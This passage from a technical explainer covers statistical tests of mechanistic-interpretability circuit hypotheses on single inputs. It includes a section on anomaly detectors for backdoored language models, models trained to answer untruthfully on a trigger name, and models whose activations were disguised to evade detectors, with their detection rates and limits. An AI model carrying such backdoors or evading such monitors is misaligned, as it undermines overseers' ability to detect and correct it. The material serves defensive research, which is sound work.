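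In the smallest version of the MambaVision classifier, replacing one block lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average over 50,000 images. The shuffled changes lowered it by almost exactly the same amount, with a 90% interval for the average difference from −0.044 to +0.016 points. This control can detect a difference where one exists, since in another classifier, DeiT-Small, the real replacement lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled one.

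A tester can adapt this control to $x$ by shuffling the difference between each replacement activation and the original one. If the shuffled changes worsen the score as much as the real ones, the bad score is weak evidence about the information those activations carry. But shuffling can put large values into channels whose values are normally small. Kousar and Zia therefore used a second control that flips the signs of some channels without changing their magnitudes.

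To test the fourth premise, the tester needs inputs on which the model uses a different mechanism. The tester can create them by fine-tuning a copy of the model to respond to a trigger phrase. If the hypothesis scores badly on all of 29 independently drawn inputs with the trigger, the tester can be 95% confident that the test detects at least 90% of such inputs. This result doesn't extend to other kinds of mechanism.

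### Ranking the score among trusted inputs

What counts as a bad score depends on how the hypothesis usually does. The tester can score $m$ inputs on which there is good reason to trust the usual mechanism and count how many of them, $k$, score as badly as $x$ or worse. Then

$$p = \frac{1 + k}{m + 1}$$

If $x$ is no different from the trusted inputs, each of the $m + 1$ inputs is equally likely to have the worst score, so the chance that $x$ has it is $1/(m+1)$, or less if there are ties. This is the smallest possible value of $p$, so reaching 0.01 requires 99 trusted inputs. If three of the 99 score as badly as $x$ or worse, $p$ is 0.04. This is a standard rank test, but applying it to circuit scores is a proposal, not an established protocol.

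The tester has to score every input the same way, with the same pool, measure and number of resamples, and exclude each input from its own source inputs. Resampling noise does not invalidate $p$ if every score contains the same amount of it, though it makes a real difference harder to detect. The trusted inputs should also be new to the researchers. If the researchers adjusted the hypothesis to fit them, even an ordinary new input will tend to score worse.

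Mistakes in the trusted set make the test less sensitive. If the model used another mechanism on two of the 99 inputs and both score worse than $x$, then $p$ cannot fall below 0.03. The test also becomes less sensitive when the hypothesis fits many ordinary inputs badly.

Ranking scrubbed losses from fixed-reference scrubbing is pointless if the trusted inputs are in the same class as $x$, because the losses then differ only by chance. The tester can instead use path patching or measure how far the scrubbed outputs are from the intact model's output on each input.

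### When the new input differs from the trusted ones

The rank test assumes that the $m + 1$ scores are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. This assumption is weaker than independence, so the tester can use the same source inputs for all of them. But a novel input may violate exchangeability. If $x$ is much longer than the trusted inputs or in another language, its score may be worse for that reason alone. A small $p$ then shows that $x$ is different, but not that the model used a different mechanism.

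*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tests ways to detect unusual behaviour, using easy questions as trusted inputs and hard ones as test inputs. In one set of science questions, the correct answer turned out to be "true" for more than 99% of the easy questions and "false" for more than 99% of the hard ones. A score that depended only on the answer would separate the two sets almost perfectly, whatever mechanism the model used.

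The best remedy is to choose trusted inputs that resemble $x$ in everything that should not matter, such as length, topic and difficulty. The model's margin between its top two answers should also be similar to its margin on $x$. The tester should choose these inputs before seeing their scores.

The way $x$ was chosen also matters. If reviewers picked $x$ because its output was the strangest of 1,000, it should not be compared with a random sample of trusted inputs. A fairer comparison would use the strangest output from each of many batches of 1,000 trusted inputs. If $x$ has no close counterparts, the tester can still report its rank but should not treat $p$ as an error rate.

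### Random circuits and matched controls

The rank test shows whether $x$ is unusual for a given circuit, but not whether the circuit matches the model better than an arbitrary part of the network would.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* tests a proposed circuit on whole datasets by comparing it with random circuits. The researchers built each random circuit by adding random paths from input to output until the circuit had a set number of connections. They drew 100 of these and required the proposed circuit to beat at least 96, which gives 95% confidence that it beats at least 90% of all such random circuits.

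The researchers tested two circuits built into networks and four that earlier work had found in trained networks. In GPT-2 small, the circuits for indirect object identification (IOI) and for choosing a later year were significantly more faithful than random circuits with up to 90% of the model's connections. The other two circuits found in trained networks, for induction and Python documentation, were more faithful than random circuits with 30% of the connections.

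Three stricter tests gave less favourable results:

| Circuit | As likely to outperform the model as the reverse | Removing it leaves no information about performance | No superfluous connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two built-in circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

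The researchers could remove about half the connections in the later-year circuit and about 20% of those in the IOI circuit with little effect on faithfulness. A circuit passes the first two tests if the data do not show a clear violation. The researchers did not study how often a bad circuit would pass these tests, so a pass may only mean that the test was too weak.

The tester can also rank the proposed circuit among random circuits of equal size on $x$ alone. If many random circuits also match the model's output on $x$, the proposed circuit's good score means little. This can happen when the model gives nearly the same output on $x$ as on the source inputs. Doing better than random circuits is still weak evidence, because a circuit can do so by including a few components that the model needs for almost any task.

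Later work has used stricter controls. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026), the task is to continue a repeated list of words. Huang chose the five most important heads of GPT-2 small on half the examples and measured the effect of removing them on the other half. Removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.412 on average. The average was 0.029 for five random heads and 0.051 for five other heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 draws of either kind had as large an average effect as the chosen heads, which gives $p = 1/1001$, or about 0.001.

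Huang then checked whether the heads mattered more for this task than for arithmetic. The difference was larger than for random heads, but $p$ was 0.078. In a larger repeat, planned in advance, $p$ rose to 0.274. The heads clearly affect the copying task, but the evidence does not show they are specific to it. A tester could run a similar check by scoring the circuit on inputs from an unrelated task. If the circuit does as well there as on $x$, its good score on $x$ may reflect general-purpose components.

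Huang also found a programming error that such controls might not reveal. The original code set part of an attention block's output to zero after the network had already mixed the heads together. The effects measured this way were almost unrelated to those of removing single heads ($r = 0.057$), and the two methods shared none of their five most important heads. Before interpreting any verdict, a tester should confirm that the code changes only the intended activations.

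### How often a flag is correct

Even an accurate test gives mostly false alarms when abnormal inputs are rare. Suppose the model uses an abnormal mechanism on 1 input in 1,000. The test flags 90% of these inputs and 1% of the normal ones. Among 100,000 inputs, the numbers would be as follows:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Normal | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
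| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 flags are correct, or about 8%. For half the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. The rank test needs about 1,100 trusted inputs to reach a $p$ that small.

A flag is much more likely to be correct if there was already a reason to suspect the input. If 1 in 10 of the inputs that reviewers send for testing is abnormal, the same test gives 90 correct flags and 9 false alarms per 1,000 inputs, so 91% of its flags are correct. A tester should therefore report how $x$ was chosen for testing as well as $p$.

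A second test with the same error rates would raise the share of flags that are correct from 8% to 89%, but only if its errors were independent of the first test's. Repeating the same test with new source inputs does not make the errors independent, because a poor pool or an unusual format affects every repetition.

A pass can look more reliable than it is. In the example, 99.99% of the inputs that pass are normal, but 99.9% of all inputs were normal to begin with. The test still misses one abnormal input in ten.

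### Experiments that flag single inputs

Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to flag outputs that a model produced for unusual internal reasons, without necessarily explaining the usual reasons. Researchers testing it typically plant the abnormal behaviour themselves, so they can check each verdict.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the prompt contained the name "Bob". A detector flagged the untruthful behaviour with an AUROC of 94%. AUROC is the probability that a random abnormal input gets a higher anomaly score than a random normal one, so chance is 50%.

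Johnston and colleagues suspected that detectors might be recognising the names rather than the faulty reasoning, so they used 16 names for each kind of behaviour. The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with four of the normal names, then were tested on hard questions with other names. In most cases, detection became harder, sometimes much harder.

One detector had an average AUROC of 0.936 on Mistral 7B but only 0.791 on Llama 3.1 8B. It also used the unlabelled test inputs as a group, which is impossible with only one new input. No detector worked well on every model and task. According to *MAD Research Update 2*, a progress report on this work from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, Llama still clearly behaved differently with the two kinds of names on the tasks where detection failed. A normal anomaly score therefore does not prove that the model used its normal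 mechanism.

EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* reports that methods that evaluated whole batches did better than methods that took one input at a time. It also reports that detectors based on the estimated causal effects of components did not consistently beat simpler detectors that used only activations.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) reports the strongest recent results. The method makes many small random changes to the model's weights and records how the loss changes on $x$ and on a set of trusted inputs, using the model's own answers as labels. If $x$ depends on the same mechanism as the trusted inputs, its loss should tend to rise and fall with theirs, so a low correlation is a reason to flag it.

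Keenan and colleagues tested this mainly on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that respond to a trigger. In language models, the AUROC was at least 0.98 for every type of backdoor they tried, including in models whose activations were disguised to fool detectors. For image classifiers, they used a benchmark score that rewards stopping an attack and penalises lost accuracy on clean inputs. The method averaged 0.93 across seven attacks and four datasets, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. In preliminary tests, it could also flag images unlike the training data, so a flag alone does not show whether the mechanism was unusual or only the input.

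A high AUROC can still go with a modest detection rate when the tester allows few false alarms. The table gives estimates for a false alarm rate of 1%, assuming that normal and abnormal scores follow bell curves of equal width. These figures are calculations, not reported results:

| AUROC | Abnormal inputs detected | Correct flags if 1 input in 1,000 is abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.791 | 12% | 1% |
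| 0.936 | 43% | 4% |
| 0.98 | 72% | 7% |
| 0.995 | 91% | 8% |

Under this assumption, the 90% detection rate in the base-rate example requires an AUROC of about 0.995.

None of these detectors tests a circuit hypothesis, so their error rates do not apply to scrubbing or path patching. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that anomaly detection first needs better ways to divide a network into mechanisms. Current methods can identify which learned features are active on an input, but not which mechanisms are active.

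### Why a pass can mislead

Even if path patching shows that the claimed paths are sufficient for $x$, other paths may also be enough to produce the same answer. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) compares this to two people throwing rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock would have broken the bottle, so it still breaks if one rock is taken away.

To check for this, the tester can also run the reverse test, with source inputs on the claimed paths and $x$ on all the others:

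| Claimed paths alone give the answer | Other paths alone give the answer | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The model needs the circuit for this answer |
| Yes | Yes | Each part is enough, or a backup takes over |
| No | Yes | The other paths can produce the answer without the circuit |
| No | No | The answer needs both parts, or the swaps disrupt the model |

Mueller notes that nobody had yet demonstrated two simultaneous mechanisms of this kind in a large language model, where the effects of several causes usually add up. But researchers had found backup components, which take over when others fail. The reverse test can also give odd results. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replacing all of the model's activations with those from a partner prompt did less damage on two tasks than replacing only the circuit's. This did not happen when the researchers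 set the activations to zero, so it is worth running the reverse test with more than one kind of replacement.

#### Backup components

When researchers remove an important component, later components often make up for part of the loss, an effect called self-repair. In the reverse test, this can make a circuit look less important than it is. The usual explanation is that a backup switches on after the removal. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating components were already active and working against the answer.

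They studied how four language models judge whether a statement is true. In each model, they found one or two neurons responsible for more than half of the verdict. They moved the activation of these core neurons in steps, from its value on one statement to its value on a matching statement with the opposite verdict. At each step, they measured how much each later component supported the original verdict. A backup that switches on should stay at its resting level until the signal is weak enough and then rise. Instead, the contributions followed nearly straight lines:

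$$E(\lambda) = a + \gamma\lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1 at the original activation and −1 at the opposite one, and $a$ is the component's contribution at the midpoint. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope $\gamma$ clearly different from zero. Of those, 52 had a negative slope, so they supported the verdict less as the core neurons supported it more. Ahmad and colleagues call these components counterweights. They also tested ten heads in the IOI circuit of GPT-2 small. Seven followed the same kind of line, and all seven were counterweights.

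This conflicts with Rushing and Nanda's earlier conclusion that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation. The new evidence supports gradual compensation in the components that Ahmad and colleagues tested, but they selected those components by the words each one promotes or suppresses. The results do not show how common counterweights are in general, or that every case of self-repair works this way.

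On either account, the model may have been using a circuit even if its answer survives the circuit's removal. The accounts differ in what a complete explanation of $x$ must include. An inactive backup played no part in the original answer, but a counterweight did, so a hypothesis that omits the counterweight is incomplete even if it passes.

#### Missing inhibitors and correlated features

A hypothesis can also pass because it leaves out two effects that offset each other. Redwood Research describes models that use a rule of thumb together with other components that suppress it where it doesn't apply. On inputs where the rule works, these inhibitors only hurt performance. Leaving them out of the hypothesis makes the rule look more powerful than it is and can hide the absence of other useful components.

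Suppose the rule adds 4 to the logit difference on $x$, an inhibitor subtracts 2, and a third component adds 2, so the model's logit difference is 4. A hypothesis that includes only the rule also gives 4 if the replacements for the other two components contribute nothing. It gets a perfect score despite omitting two components with substantial effects. Removing those two components one at a time would reveal their effects, unless another component compensates.

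If two features always occur together in the pool, causal scrubbing permits the same swaps for both, so it cannot show which one the model uses. Mueller gives the example of two neurons, one for geographical terms and one for political terms, that both help a model predict country names. On a narrow set of prompts, their effects may be nearly the same.

The tester can separate the features by writing source inputs that match $x$ on the claimed feature but not on the other one. If the score gets worse, the model may be using the other feature, or the new prompts may be unusual in some other way. A second set of source inputs, which match $x$ only on the other feature, helps to decide between these explanations. Neither set can distinguish two calculations that always give the same result, as *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* demonstrates.

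### Testing an explanation on another task

Causal scrubbing author Buck Shlegeris regretted believing that the method's numbers were easy to interpret. He thought a low score could mean either that an explanation was mostly right but lacked some minor factors, or that it was basically wrong. He would have been sympathetic to calling an explanation basically correct if it had scored 95%, but the scores in Redwood's experiments were too low to show which was true.

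He proposed using the score to search for explanations and then judging those explanations by what people can do with them. For example, researchers might use an explanation to construct inputs that fool the model, or to tell which of two mechanisms the model is using. He compared this with training a language model to predict text and then judging it by the quality of its writing.

In a later review, Shlegeris still considered the score the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation covers. But he had come to doubt that researchers could produce very faithful explanations of anything beyond toy models, and he recommended judging methods by how well they perform on practical tasks. A commenter replied that causal scrubbing had been used with decent success on small models, and that explanations of how they do modular arithmetic had held up quite well.

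A practical task for a single input is to predict how the answer will change when someone edits the prompt. The tester should write down the predictions first and compare them with predictions from a person who sees only the prompt and the answer. Otherwise, correct predictions might come from common sense rather than the circuit.

A recent experiment shows why the comparison is necessary. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for unexpected behaviour in language models and tested explanations of it by editing the prompts. AI agents with tools for reading the model's activations predicted the results of these edits no better than agents that only read the transcript. The experiment did not test circuit hypotheses, but a circuit that passes on $x$ could also fail to improve predictions of the model's behaviour.

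### When to accept a verdict

The following conditions are a proposal based on this evidence. To accept a fail on $x$, the tester should be able to show that:

- the score of $x$ is extreme among comparable trusted inputs, at a level of $p$ fixed in advance;
- new resamples and a second suitable pool give the same verdict;
- shuffled changes of the same size do clearly less damage.

Under these conditions, the hypothesis does not account for the model's output on $x$. To claim that a particular other mechanism produced the output, the tester also needs evidence for that mechanism. For example, the tester could show that a hypothesis about that mechanism passes on $x$ and that removing the mechanism changes the answer.

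To accept a pass, the tester should be able to show that:

- the circuit matches the model on $x$ better than nearly all random circuits of the same size and similar layers;
- the other paths alone do not reproduce the answer;
- the test usually fails on inputs where the model uses a known alternative mechanism;
- source inputs that separate the claimed feature from its likely rivals do not worsen the score.

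A pass then supports the claim that the circuit produced this answer, but only against the alternatives the tester has tried. If path patching is the only test, the claim covers which paths mattered but not what information they carried.

In all other cases, the tester should withhold judgement. This applies when $x$ has no comparable trusted inputs, when the verdict changes with the pool or the measure, or when the model's output on $x$ barely differs from its output on the source inputs. It also applies when the circuit and the other paths can each produce the answer alone, because the result doesn't show which the model relied on.
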